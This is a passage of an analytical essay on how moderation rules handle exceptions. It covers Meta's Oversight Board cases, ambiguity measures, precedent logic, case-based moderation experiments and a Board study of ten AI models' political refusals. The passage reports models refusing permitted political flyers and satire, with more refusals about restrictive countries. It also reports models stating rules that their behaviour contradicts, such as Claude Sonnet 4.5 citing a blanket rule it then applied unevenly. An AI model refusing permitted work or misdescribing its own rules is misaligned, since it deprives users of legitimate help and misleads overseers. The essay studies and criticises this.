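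The second range is weak evidence about exceptions. Each model stated only four to nine rules of that kind, and all the mismatches came from requests that met none of the stated conditions. The study therefore shows that models often helped when their own rules required a refusal, but it shows very little about whether they would help someone who met a condition, such as a nurse with a professional reason for asking. The four models are also old by the standards of late 2026.

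In some mismatches, the problem is the stated rule rather than the behaviour. DeepSeek-V3.1's stated rule was to refuse all requests for religious proselytising, but it wrote a Facebook post promoting Hinduism when asked, which seems fine. The method also has a flaw, because Mittal used DeepSeek-V3.1, one of the four models, to classify the stated rules and describes it as external to them. A second model agreed with 87% of its classifications.

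The four models stated the same type of rule for only five of the 45 kinds of request, a finding that doesn't depend much on these problems. A company that wants a particular exception should write it down and test it, rather than take a model's description of its own behaviour as proof that the exception works.

### When people read the policy differently

Some exceptions are so vague that no judge, human or machine, could apply them consistently. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, propose a way to detect this before a rule takes effect. They show a policy and a set of concrete cases to a varied group of readers. For each case, readers say whether the policy permits it and whether the policy prohibits it. If *p* is the share who think it is permitted, then:

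disagreement about the case = 4 × *p* × (1 − *p*)

If 30 readers split evenly on a case, the case gets a score of 1. A split of 27 to 3 gives 0.36, and full agreement gives 0. A reader who thinks the policy neither permits nor prohibits the case counts as half a yes. The policy's ambiguity score is the average over all the cases.

The researchers tried this with 20 university speech policies, 20 cases adapted from real campus controversies, and 30 American readers per policy, balanced by political party. Then they replaced the readers with language models playing people such as a student activist or a university administrator. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.48, where 1 would mean identical rankings of the policies. Asking a model directly how ambiguous each policy was worked much worse.

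A correlation of 0.48 on 20 policies is too low to replace human readers, but simulated readers could be an inexpensive first check. Meta could have used either method to test the undefined phrase "sensational context" in its rule about footage of non-consensual touching. If readers split evenly on whether a news clip about harassment is sensational, Meta would have to define the phrase, because a better judge model wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

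Researchers differ on whether a policy writer should always try to remove this kind of disagreement. According to Dong and colleagues, a team led by Luxi He measured how much judge models disagreed about the same rule, and sought to reduce the disagreement by refining the rule and by telling the models how to interpret it.

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) objects that this treats disagreement as noise, when people have legitimate reasons to disagree about what counts as harmful or hateful. If a model picks one meaning of a contested word and presents the result as a plain application of the rule, the user can't see that there was a choice. The paper calls this ambiguity collapse.

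One of their examples is an Iowa school district that used ChatGPT to screen its catalogue because a law banned library books depicting "sex acts". Readers would disagree about whether some passages in the Bible count, but a librarian can't tell from the model's yes or no that the book is a borderline case. On this view, agreement between models can make matters worse, because if they all interpret "sex acts" in the same way, that interpretation will look like the only possible one.

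An obvious reply is that a platform must either leave a post up or restrict it, so somebody must settle what the words mean. First-line reviewers already do this with little discretion, and users rarely learn when a reviewer was unsure. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that people and institutions settle ambiguous terms all the time and that models often have to choose. They think models are different because the same system answers so many questions, users tend to treat its output as final, and there is usually no identifiable author or procedure to challenge.

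The first of these concerns is serious for a large platform, where a single model could apply a questionable reading to millions of posts. The last one depends on how the platform uses the model. If the platform publishes the definition it gives the model, critics have a text to challenge, which they didn't have with Meta's internal guidance.

Vague rules could also have a political benefit, because people with different values can support the same words. Dong and colleagues looked for this effect in data from public consultations in Taiwan and Austria and found that more ambiguous proposals didn't win more support across opposing groups. This is only modest evidence against the idea, since they measured ambiguity with simulated readers and the proposals weren't moderation rules.

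For context exceptions, it seems best to define terms where people can agree on a definition, and to send the remaining borderline cases to someone with the authority to decide them. The judge model must then be able to recognise a borderline case. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a method from Dave Willner, one of CoPE's creators. The model checks a post against several paraphrases of the same policy, and if the verdicts differ, the post goes to the people who write the policy. This method identifies borderline cases through the sensitivity to wording that Weng and colleagues measured.

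This could create a lot of work, since inconsistent verdicts on 5% of a million posts would leave 50,000 for people to review. The method may also stop working as models improve. GPT-5.6-sol changed its verdict no more often after rewording than on a rerun, so it might give the same verdict on a contested case under every paraphrase, and the case would never be flagged.

Comparing different models might work better. In the study of wording, pairs of judges agreed on only 63% to 88% of identical items. But models with similar training may share a reading that many people would reject, so the platform would still need to ask a varied group of people about a sample of cases. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also suggest a model could compare a post with past decisions instead of applying an abstract definition.

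### Meta's plan to use language models

In March 2026, Meta announced a plan to use language models to enforce its content rules, and the Oversight Board followed in October with a call for evidence. The Board's earlier cases give some idea of which mistakes such models could prevent.

A capable model could read a Portuguese title inside a picture, or all eight images of a poem, if Meta's systems sent it the whole post. They failed to do that for the poem's reviewers. A judge model also can't learn about a medicine shortage in Sri Lanka from a post and a policy alone.

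Bad guidance would also remain a problem. A model that followed Meta's internal guidance on sexual solicitation would remove the American couple's posts about their surgery fundraiser, probably more consistently than human reviewers, several of whom left the posts up.

Meta should report how often its models apply each exception correctly, to show whether the plan is working. For the cancer exception, a tester could collect permitted posts, pair each with a similar post that breaks the rule, and count the mistakes in both groups. The tester should then move the exception to a different place in the policy, rerun the same prompts, and repeat the test in languages such as Portuguese and Urdu. Meta could start with posts from the Board's cases that it has already admitted removing wrongly, including the 15 cancer posts and the poem.

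## Can a model learn exceptions from past decisions?

Some exceptions are easier to recognise in a case than to define in a policy. A reviewer who gets a protest poem containing a slur could compare it with the Argentine poem the Oversight Board ruled on. Courts in common-law countries such as England and the United States develop much of their law this way.

An AI system can use past decisions as training labels, examples or binding precedents, and these uses preserve different amounts of the decisions' written reasons.

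A classifier that learns from labels is trained on the old posts and their outcomes, but not on the reasons for those outcomes. A written exception covered the Brazilian cancer post, while the Colombian protest video needed an allowance, but both would be labeled "allowed".

An operator can also look up a few similar past decisions whenever a new post arrives and show them to a judge model as examples. The model could also read the reasons for those decisions, but in the tests described below it saw only the old posts and their outcomes.

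If the operator treats decisions as binding precedents, the system must reject any verdict that contradicts them. The reasons given for a decision matter most here, because they determine which other cases it applies to.

### How a precedent limits later decisions

The philosopher John Horty's reason model defines when a new decision contradicts an old one. It describes each case by its factors, the facts that count for or against one side. Canavotto's *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases* states the definitions for plaintiffs and defendants, but they work just as well for allowing and removing posts.

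Suppose a post has one factor against it, nudity, and two in its favour, medical text and an awareness campaign. A panel allows the post and gives both favourable factors as its reason. The panel has thereby ranked the two sides:

{nudity} < {medical text, awareness campaign}

In general, whoever decides a case ranks the stated reason above every combination of opposing factors in that case. The same ranking applies to any stronger reason, meaning one that adds factors on the same side. A collection of decisions is inconsistent if it contains opposite rankings of the same two sets of factors.

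Now a second post arrives with the same three factors and a new one, sexual solicitation. The reviewer has several options:

| Decision | Stated reason | Consistent with the precedent? |
|---|---|---|
| Remove | Nudity | No |
| Remove | Sexual solicitation | Yes |
| Remove | Nudity and sexual solicitation | Yes |
| Allow | Medical text and awareness campaign | Yes |

A reviewer who cites only nudity to justify removing the post contradicts the panel, which decided that the medical text and the campaign together outweighed nudity. Citing solicitation avoids this contradiction because the panel never weighed it. The precedent doesn't settle whether the post should come down, so the reviewer still has to judge how serious the solicitation is.

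The reason a reviewer gives also affects later cases. If the reviewer cites solicitation alone, later reviewers can't allow a post that has only medical text, a campaign and solicitation, even though it shows no nudity. They can still decide that post either way if the reviewer cites nudity and solicitation together.

Horty also described a simpler model, the result model, which ignores the stated reasons for a decision. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) explains that under this model, a new case must follow a precedent only if it has every factor that supported the precedent's outcome and no additional factors against it.

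The difference matters for a patient who posts a photograph of her symptoms in March, with medical text but not as part of a campaign. Under the result model, the panel's decision doesn't protect her. Under the reason model, her protection depends on the reasons the panel gave. If the panel had cited only the medical text, reviewers would have to allow her post. Because it cited both the text and the campaign, they can remove the post without contradicting the panel. A dataset that records only outcomes therefore omits information about whom an exception protects.

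### When precedents conflict

Real collections of decisions contain contradictions. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* gives an example with two cases about products. The defendant loses the first case but wins the second, even though the second has fewer factors in the defendant's favour and more against. When a third case comes up, the first precedent requires a ruling for the plaintiff and the second requires a ruling for the defendant.

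Horty's original definition requires the whole collection of past decisions to stay consistent, so once it contains a single contradiction, no further decision is permissible. Canavotto develops a repair that Horty had suggested, which permits a new decision as long as it adds no new contradictions.

Suppose the panel in the earlier example had allowed its post because of the medical text alone. A second panel then removes a post with medical text, nudity and sexual solicitation, and carelessly gives nudity as its only reason. The panels now disagree about whether medical text outweighs nudity. A third post has all four factors: medical text, a campaign, nudity and solicitation.

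The reviewer can't remove the third post for nudity alone. The first panel ranked medical text and a campaign together above nudity, and the second panel never ranked those two below it, so removing the post for that reason would create a new contradiction. Similarly, the reviewer can't allow the post because of the medical text alone. But the reviewer can remove it for nudity and solicitation, or allow it for the medical text and the campaign. The old conflict remains, and the reviewer has to give a fuller reason than either panel did.

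Canavotto proves that a reviewer always has at least one permissible decision, even when precedents contradict each other. A computer can also check a proposed decision quickly. With 20 factors on each side, a direct check would compare 2⁴⁰ pairs of reasons, or about a trillion. Canavotto's shortcut needs at most *p* + 2*q* comparisons, where *p* is the number of precedents for the other outcome and *q* the number for the proposed one, so 500 precedents on each side would require at most 1,500 comparisons.

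Another way to handle a conflict is to ask which precedent has authority. *When Precedents Clash* (2024) adds the date and the court to each case. For example, a decision doesn't bind a second court that rules on the same day or in the same week, because that court may not have been able to read the first court's reasons. A platform could similarly rank a Board ruling above a first-line reviewer's decision.

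Consistency is fairly easy to achieve, though. The Board's two decisions about videos of prisoners of war pass Horty's test, despite seeming hard to reconcile, because a single difference between the videos is enough to avoid a contradiction. Any two posts differ in some way, so a reviewer who may invent new factors can avoid following almost any precedent. How much precedent constrains reviewers therefore depends on the rules about which factors count.

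### Case law for AI systems

Feng, Chen and colleagues at the University of Washington brought this idea to AI alignment in *Case Repositories* (2023), with funding from OpenAI. They proposed a way to build a collection of cases for AI systems and tried out parts of it on requests for legal advice.

The researchers started with 33 questions, many from a Reddit forum. In one, the owner of a mobile game company with millions of American users asked what the company's legal strategy should be. They then held six online workshops with 20 legal experts. For each question, the experts considered five kinds of response: a content warning, a refusal, general advice, a specific answer or a follow-up question. They discussed which responses were appropriate and which facts would change their minds. For the game company, these facts included where it operated, whether minors played its games and what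 its advertisers did with user data.

GPT-4 then wrote variations of each question by changing one such fact. In one version the advertisers collected no data, in another they collected it separately, and in a third they shared it with the company. In the last step, members of the public rate how appropriate and how harmful each response would be, and correct cases that make no sense.

This is a good way to find factors, because the Board's published decisions usually show one post and one outcome, and readers often have to guess which details were decisive. Someone could take the Brazilian cancer post and ask experts about versions without the title, without the campaign or with a link to a shop. However, Feng and colleagues didn't test whether a model behaves better with such a repository.

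Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Case Law Grounding*, did test a use of past cases, in work that first appeared in 2023. Their method has three steps:

- a program finds the 15 past cases whose text is most similar to the new one;
- a person or a language model marks each of them as a precedent or as not applicable;
- the outcomes of the chosen precedents determine the new decision.

The experiments tested the method on comments from three Reddit communities, which moderators had kept or removed, and on social media posts that two groups of people had rated for toxicity. The comparison group judged the same kind of content using the existing rules or rating guidelines. 95 people took part in total. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the decisions were with cases than with rules.

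| Task | People | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, as rated by people who had seen such posts but not been targets | +16.7 | +23.6 |
| Toxicity, as rated by people who had also been targets | +19.1 | +20.8 |
| Reddit: Coronavirus | +23.3 | +23.9 |
| Reddit: Games | +16.0 | +32.9 |
| Reddit: AmItheAsshole (judging people's behaviour) | +3.3 | +10.6 |

The differences in the last row could easily be due to chance. Chen and Zhang suspect that AmItheAsshole was so lenient about ambiguous comments that cases could add little.

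Participants also gave their own verdicts after choosing the precedents. In four of the five groups, these free verdicts were not significantly better than verdicts based on rules. People did better only when the precedents they had chosen decided the outcome. The pattern was reversed in AmItheAsshole, where free verdicts beat the rules by 20 points.

The test measured how well people reproduced what a community had already decided, which favors a method that copies the community's decisions. The result is therefore weaker support for binding precedents than it first appears. If Meta had used this method with its past removals of breast cancer posts as precedents, it would have kept removing similar posts.

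Chen and Zhang's precedents are also much simpler than Horty's. Participants marked whether an old case applied but not why, and the old decisions came without reasons. Nobody can tell from such a decision whether the medical text or the campaign saved a post, so the method can't detect when a reviewer removes the next post for a reason the panel rejected.

Accuracy stopped improving at about three retrieved cases for one toxicity group and five for Coronavirus, but was still rising at ten for Games. Results were unpredictable with only one to three cases.

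### Should rules or cases come first?

In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) gives the legal argument for using cases and compares them with Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of having a model judge its own answers by a written list of principles. Principles are easy to publish and debate, but words like "fairness" are vague. The model interprets them using what it learned in training, and people may not discover that interpretation until the model is in use. Cases are more specific, and people can often agree on a case when they disagree about the principle behind it.

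The last point fits the Board's experience. Its members agreed that the ayahuasca post should stay up but disagreed on how Meta should change the rule. A repository could record the agreed outcome and leave the disagreement about the rule unresolved. But a model would still have to decide how to handle a post praising ayahuasca use at a party, and the members' proposals would lead to different decisions.

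Caputo recognises this problem in law. When several rules fit the precedents equally well, judges choose among them by considering justice or good policy. Cases therefore don't remove the need for principles, and Caputo argues for using both.

When writing the essay, Caputo knew of no language model trained on such a case repository. The essay appeared in May 2026 but dates mostly from spring 2024, so this may have changed. Caputo has started working with the Washington researchers and so has a stake in their approach.

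### Do retrieved cases help newer systems?

*Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, October 2026) tested two models, Jev and Laya, with retrieved cases. Both models read ordinary text, as a language model does, but return a choice or a probability instead of a written answer. For each post, the researchers gave the models the five most similar past posts and their outcomes, but not the reasons for those outcomes.

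In their most useful comparison, a model gets the full written rules, with or without the five cases. The model has to name the rule a post breaks or say that the post breaks none. The table shows how often the model was exactly right.

| Test | Jev, rules only | Jev, rules and cases | Laya, rules only | Laya, rules and cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six large Reddit communities | 52.7% | 65.1% | 38.1% | 36.7% |
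| Reddit test set, all communities | 48.4% | 53.6% | 35.8% | 37.1% |
| Facebook's hate speech rules | 29.4% | 51.6% | 6.2% | 15.5% |

Cases clearly helped Jev, but half of the Reddit comments broke no rule, so a system that always answered "no violation" would score 50%.

The cases mostly helped Jev identify violations, but for exceptions it matters more whether a model leaves permitted posts alone, and there the cases made almost no difference. In the six large communities, Jev named the broken rule in 62.3% of violations with the cases, up from 37.1% without them, while the share of permitted comments it cleared fell slightly, from 68.3% to 67.8%. On the wider Reddit test, that share rose only from 61.4% to 63.2%.

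This may be because the program looks for similar text. A breast cancer notice can resemble a sex chat line ad more than it resembles another permitted post, especially if the notice and the ad use the same photograph. Chen and Zhang's second step, in which someone rejects cases that don't apply, should help.

Another result suggests that Jev relied heavily on resemblance between cases. In one version of the Facebook test, the researchers withheld the written rules and replaced the policy names in the retrieved cases with arbitrary codes. Jev still gave the exact answer 52.5% of the time, slightly more often than with meaningful names (50.9%), though it could hardly have been reasoning about what the policies were for.

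Giving a model past cases can also make it less accurate. On a set of tweets that people had labelled offensive or not, Laya's accuracy fell from 74.5% to 52.9% when it was given five labelled examples, because it classified far more tweets as offensive. An operator would have to test each model before giving it precedents.

Jev's confidence scores could help decide which posts to send to a person. In the six large communities, 45% of its decisions had a confidence score of at least 80%, and 79.5% of those were right. That is better than its overall accuracy, but about one in five of these decisions would still be wrong.

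### Learning an exception from a mistake

A developer can use mistakes to rewrite the policy instead of comparing each new post with old ones. *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automates this. The system starts with an empty rulebook and a set of texts with known answers, and improves the rulebook in rounds.

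If a rule covers a text that it shouldn't, a language model proposes an exception, and another model call rewrites the rule to include that exception. If the rules miss a text they should cover, the system drafts a new rule. It then tests the candidate rules on separate validation examples and selects the small set that works best, with a penalty for each additional rule.

For nudity, the system might start with a rule to remove every photograph of an uncovered nipple. Removing the Brazilian post would count as a mistake, and the model might propose an exception for pictures with medical text. People could read the new rule and reject it before it took effect, which they can't do with the numbers inside a classifier.

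Zhou and colleagues tested this on contracts, decisions on academic papers, and hospital records, but not on content moderation. For the hospital records, the system had to predict whether a patient would be readmitted. One learned rule predicts readmission for cancer patients who go home while their disease is unstable or under intensive treatment. Its exception covers stable patients who haven't started treatment and have no new complications. In one test case, a patient was waiting for biopsy results. A model without the rulebook predicted readmission, while the fully trained system identified that treatment hadn't begun and correctly predicted no readmission.

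The table shows the effect of adding the learned rulebook to a model's instructions. The scores are F1, averaged over the possible answers.

| Task | GPT-4.1-mini without rulebook | With rulebook | Qwen3-4B without rulebook | With rulebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 0.743 | 0.790 | 0.668 | 0.640 |
| Paper decisions | 0.789 | 0.795 | 0.707 | 0.681 |
| Hospital readmission | 0.517 | 0.597 | 0.517 | 0.561 |

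Qwen3-4B, the smaller model, did worse on two of the three tasks. Zhou and colleagues got much better results from it by training it on reasoning that a larger model had produced using the rulebook. The trained model works without the rulebook, so it takes less compute to run, but an operator who wanted to change an exception would presumably have to train it again.

### Fitting exceptions to a handful of cases

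Zhou and colleagues had about 1,000 validation examples for each task. The Oversight Board publishes far fewer decisions in a year, and those are spread across all of Meta's rules. With so few cases, a model can easily propose an exception that fits all of them for the wrong reason.

Suppose posts can have any of 200 irrelevant features, such as a pink background or an even number of words, and each occurs in half of all posts, independently of the others. Five wrongly removed posts will then share about 200 × (1/2)⁵ ≈ 6 irrelevant features by chance. A model that looks for what the five posts share could mistake any of these features for the exception.

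Fifteen posts would reduce the expected number to 0.006, but only if the posts were independent. Breast cancer posts from one October campaign may all be pink, so treating them as independent would make a coincidence look like strong evidence.

Posts that Meta was right to remove are useful too. If the exception must cover the five wrongly removed posts and none of five rightly removed ones, the expected number of coincidences falls from about 6 to 0.2. The most useful of these rightly removed posts differ from the permitted posts in one fact, like the variations that Feng and colleagues generated. For example, an advertisement for a sex chat line with a pink background would rule out "pink" as an exception.

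The system can also make an exception too narrow. An exception for "eight photographs of symptoms under a Portuguese title" would fit the Brazilian post but help almost nobody else. Zhou and colleagues' penalty doesn't prevent this because it counts only rules, so a rule with twelve exceptions gets the same penalty as a rule with none. Meta's nudity standard became unworkable because people kept adding exceptions and factors, and a program could add them much faster. A developer should therefore also penalize each exception and require it to work on posts from other users, languages and months.

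### Getting the factors right

Horty's model makes the reasoning precise only after someone has listed the factors. Meta's internal guidance treated a link to a surgery fundraiser as an offer of sex. A system that followed this guidance would record "sexual solicitation" as a new factor in the American couple's posts and cite it to remove them. The removal would be wrong, but it would not contradict any medical precedent.

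The model also assumes that each factor always favours the same side, which isn't true in the Board's cases. Press restrictions favour a government's critics but not Hun Sen, so the list would need one factor for restrictions in the critics' cases and another for restrictions in his. Some facts are a matter of degree, such as how explicit a threat is. Other researchers have extended the model to factors with several values, but somebody still has to assign those values.

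Even a detailed ruling may not show which factors were essential. When the Board restored the video of the Colombian protest, it mentioned, among other things, that the slur occurred only once. Suppose another outlet posts a video of a march in which the crowd repeats the slur ten times. If the single use was part of the Board's reason, a reviewer can remove the new video because of the slur. If the Board would have restored the first video even with repeated slurs, removing the new one contradicts the precedent. A language model could suggest either reading, but choosing between them is a policy decision, so a person should approve the list of essential factors for every precedent before a system relies on it.

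With an approved list, an operator could split the work between a judge model and an ordinary program. The model would find the factors in a new post and cite the evidence for each, and the program would compare the proposed decision with the precedents. The program would block a removal justified only by nudity if the post also had medical text and a campaign. A post with a factor that no precedent covers would go to a person. This would prevent some repeated mistakes, but only if the judge model had detected the medical text.

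### Old rules and summary decisions

Precedents also lose force when the rules change. Meta loosened its policies in January 2025, and later that year the Oversight Board asked the company to assess the effect on human rights, as the Washington Examiner's *Meta oversight board wants company to address 'human rights impact'* reported. An earlier ruling that a post broke the old hate speech rule may be no guide to the new one. The Board's charter allows for this, because it ties a precedent's weight to similarity in facts and policies.

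Parts of a ruling can remain useful after the rules change. The Board's human-rights test stays the same when Meta edits its policy, so the finding that removing the Brazilian post protected nobody would still count against a stricter nudity rule. A system should therefore store the reasons that depend on Meta's wording separately, and set aside only those when the wording changes.

Many rulings are summary decisions, which don't set precedent, such as the Oversight Board's *Multiple Case Decision* (2025) on 15 breast cancer posts. They are still good examples for training or retrieval, because Meta agreed that it had made a mistake. But an operator who makes them binding gives them an authority that the Board withheld. A cautious compromise would be to apply the result model, so that each decision protects only posts with at least as much in their favour as the original post and nothing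 more against them.

None of the experiments described here used the Board's decisions. A fair test would give a model the decisions up to a certain date and ask it to decide the later cases and identify which factors mattered. The later cases would need to be newer than the model's training data, because otherwise the model might reproduce decisions from that data.

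## Do lessons from removed posts apply to refused requests?

The Oversight Board's precedents concern published posts. When a model refuses a request, a reviewer usually has only the request to examine. This and several other differences affect how far the Board's reasoning applies to AI models.

### How a refusal differs from a removal

Wrongful refusals are harder to identify than wrongful removals because the refused answer was never written. A reviewer can see that a photograph in a removed post shows a symptom, or that a slur occurs only once, but has to imagine what a model would have written. A request for a poem about a dictator's downfall, for example, could have produced satire or a call to murder. This uncertainty is also a reason to refuse less readily, because the developer can let the model write the poem and check it before the user sees it.

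Unlike most posts, chats are usually private. Some of Meta's rules protect people who might come across a picture or a slur without wanting to. A historian who asks a model to translate a racist leaflet has chosen to read it, and nobody else sees the translation unless the historian shares it. Rules against shock and offence therefore need much wider exceptions in a chat, if such rules are needed there at all. But privacy also makes mistakes harder to notice, because a wrongful refusal usually annoys one user and leaves no public record, whereas removing "Napalm Girl" brought Meta worldwide criticism.

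A post mostly does harm through its audience, while a model's answer mostly does harm through what the user does with it. The Board could judge Hun Sen's threat by his office, his followers and his record, but a model often has no information about the person asking. Warning screens and age limits don't help if the user wants instructions for hurting someone. In biology, where developers worry about mass casualties, this lack of information may justify refusing some honest people. But many medical answers are in any textbook, so refusing to give them prevents little harm.

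Finally, a refused user can rephrase the request. The person who asked about Adderall lost a post and was restricted for 30 days, while someone refused by a model may lose only a minute. This is the best reason to treat a wrongful refusal as less serious than a wrongful removal. But rephrasing also helps dishonest users, since anyone can add "I'm a nurse". It requires the user to guess what went wrong, and it doesn't help someone whose bank or employer has built the model into a product and written the prompts.

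The analogy is weakest for requests for dangerous instructions. It is much stronger for flyers, poems and translations, because people often want these for an audience and the Board would judge them in much the same way if they were posted.

### What developers' own rules permit

OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as its formal framework for model behaviour. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through the February 2025 version in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. Several of its rules work like the exceptions on social media:

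- *Creative and educational work.* The model shouldn't produce erotica or extreme gore, except in scientific, historical, news, creative or similar contexts where it is appropriate.
- *Medicine.* The model should give people information that helps them understand their options, without giving regulated professional advice.
- *Politics.* No topic is off limits merely because it is sensitive. The model can write general persuasive material, but shouldn't help manipulate particular people or groups by exploiting their characteristics.

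OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an August 2026 update that mainly concerned teenagers, false premises and being clear about what a model can do. The summary doesn't mention any change to these exceptions.

Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement. Its *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks the model to weigh values such as education, creative work and political freedom against possible harm. Since the model usually can't verify who is asking, it should imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the response that would be best across that group. Good evidence that a user is a doctor can justify a fuller answer about medication doses. When a novelist asks for a realistic crime scene, the model has to weigh the request's creative value against the chance that someone will use the details to cause harm. On contested political questions, the model should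 give balanced information and generally not volunteer its own opinion. Anthropic notes that some of its specialised models don't fully fit the document.

A sensible way to handle unverifiable claims is to consider everyone who might send the same message. Suppose 1,000 people ask how much paracetamol is dangerous and five of them intend to misuse the answer. The packet leaflet already contains a warning, so refusing all 1,000 would do little to stop those five. Five in 1,000 would be alarming if the question were about making a pathogen spread more easily.

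But a user can't easily check how the model has done this weighing. A written exception for "news" gives the user something to point to, although people can disagree about what counts as news. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, the law professor Yuval Shany argues that if Anthropic thought the constitution was inaccessible to the public, it should have written a version that suited the public better. His argument resembles the legality condition in the Board's human-rights test.

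According to the *LLM Civic Discourse Convening Topic Primer*, Anthropic aims for even-handedness in political answers and OpenAI for objectivity, while reporting suggests that Google's Gemini has been much more reticent. None of these approaches makes clear whether a model should write a protest flyer. But it would be hard to call a model even-handed if it wrote a flyer against an American president and refused to write one against a Chinese president.

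Publishing a rule doesn't ensure that models follow it. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents OpenAI's own tests of how well its models follow its Model Spec. The Oversight Board has run external tests on several companies' models.

### The Board's test of ten models

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI with requests about ten governments. It covered five "restrictive" places, which enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and five "permissive" ones, which have no such laws or rarely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States).

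Two of the seven prompts asked for material critical of the authority, namely a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. Three asked for a yes or no opinion: whether the authority had done a good job, whether there were good reasons to protest against it, and whether the user should support it. The last two asked for an argument justifying violence against the authority and a satirical limerick depicting or endorsing such violence.

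Each prompt had four versions for each place, naming a leader, the leader's office, an institution or the government as a whole. The researchers sent every version to every model five times in March 2026. Of the 14,000 requests, 476 failed for technical reasons, leaving 13,524 responses.

To count refusals, people labelled 1,090 responses. The team then used CoPE, the judge model from Zentropi, to build a separate classifier for each prompt, and reworded the instructions until the classifiers scored 99% on those labels. On 390 other responses, which people labelled without seeing the classifiers' results, the classifiers were right 97% of the time. A flyer that praised its target or stayed neutral counted as a refusal, so the figures include some refusals that a user might not notice.

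Models refused 14% of the requests for critical material about permissive places and 34% of those about restrictive places. After allowing for differences between models, places and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times higher for restrictive places. The 95% range runs from 2.8 to 27, partly because there were only ten places to compare. The averages also hide large differences between models:

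| Model | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Given averages of 14% and 34%, the other two models, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 mini, must together have refused about 45% of requests about permissive places and two-thirds of those about restrictive places.

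The legal setting made no significant difference to refusals of the other prompts. Models refused 41% of the opinion questions about both groups and more than 90% of the requests involving violence. When they gave an opinion, they were more likely to say that users should support permissive governments, but also more likely to say that there were no good reasons to protest against restrictive ones. Of the 232 responses that discouraged protest in restrictive places, 57% mentioned risk, compared with 12% of the 145 such responses about permissive places. Many of the responses about restrictive places therefore appear to reflect concern for the protester's safety rather than support for the government. DeepSeek's two models are a likely exception, since they always discouraged protest against Chinese authorities.

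A model can refuse less without being better at telling requests apart. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast wrote all the critical flyers and poems, but they were also the most willing to write about violence. Gemini 3 Flash wrote a justification for violence against the authorities in 46% of cases.

### Are models applying foreign censorship laws?

The Board, which sent its requests from Australia, warns of "censorship-by-proxy", in which models extend a repressive government's restrictions to people in free countries. It gives the example of demonstrators in Brisbane who get less help from models with flyers for protests against events in China or Saudi Arabia.

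The flyer prompt didn't test this situation very well. It began "There is a protest in [the country in question]" and never mentioned Australia. A request for a flyer against the Thai king therefore suggested that someone would hand it out in Thailand and might go to prison. The limerick prompt didn't mention a protest, and most models refused it less often than the flyer. The Board should repeat the test with a protest in Brisbane. If the gap between the two groups of countries stayed the same, the case for censorship-by-proxy would be much stronger.

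Taiwan also complicates the explanation. It strongly protects free speech, yet requests about it had the fifth-highest refusal rate, above the rate for one of the restrictive places. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests for critical material about Taiwan and only 7.5% of those about the other permissive places. Models may be avoiding subjects that are sensitive in their training data, whether or not the criticism is illegal. Turkey complicates the explanation in the other direction, because Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick produced every requested flyer against President Erdoğan.

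The Board says it can't determine the cause. Board member Nicolas Suzor, in *An Export We Don’t Want*, thinks inadequate checks by developers could explain many of the effects, without deliberate censorship. In *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, Osmonbekov (2026) describes a *Nature* study that shows how training data could contribute. The researchers further trained Meta's Llama 2 on 6,400 examples of Chinese state-scripted news. The retrained model gave a more Beijing-friendly answer than the original nearly 80% of the time.

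The same researchers asked commercial models political questions in Chinese and English. The Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in 88.2% of comparisons for Claude Opus and 84% for GPT-4o. These results concern slanted answers rather than refusals, but they suggest that the Board's English-only test could have missed part of the problem.

The study also used only seven prompts. The Board tested models through programming interfaces, with the cloud providers' extra safety filters switched off, so people using a chatbot app may get different results. The study already describes older models, since OpenAI had begun rolling out GPT-5.6 Sol a week before the Board published it.

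The companies have said almost nothing in reply to the Oversight Board's study. Tang (2026), in *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*, reported that several had not immediately answered the Associated Press. Osmonbekov reported that Meta declined to comment to Fortune and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google didn't respond. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* questioned whether the study would have any effect, since the Board has no formal way to influence these companies and only Meta has publicly shown interest in working with it.

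Outside commentary on the findings has been more favourable. In *Chilling Political Dissent*, Calvert (2026) compares the study with a proposed US Federal Trade Commission policy against hidden ideological distortion in AI answers. He points out that all but one of the Commission's examples are hypothetical, while the Board has data. That is a fair point in the Board's favour, although the data show a pattern of refusals without revealing its cause.

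### Rules that seemed not to exist

Models often cited a general rule when they refused. When asked for a flyer against Erdoğan, Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied that it couldn't target specific world leaders and added, "This applies to any political figure, regardless of country." It then produced all five requested flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles, but refused all five against Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince and the Thai king.

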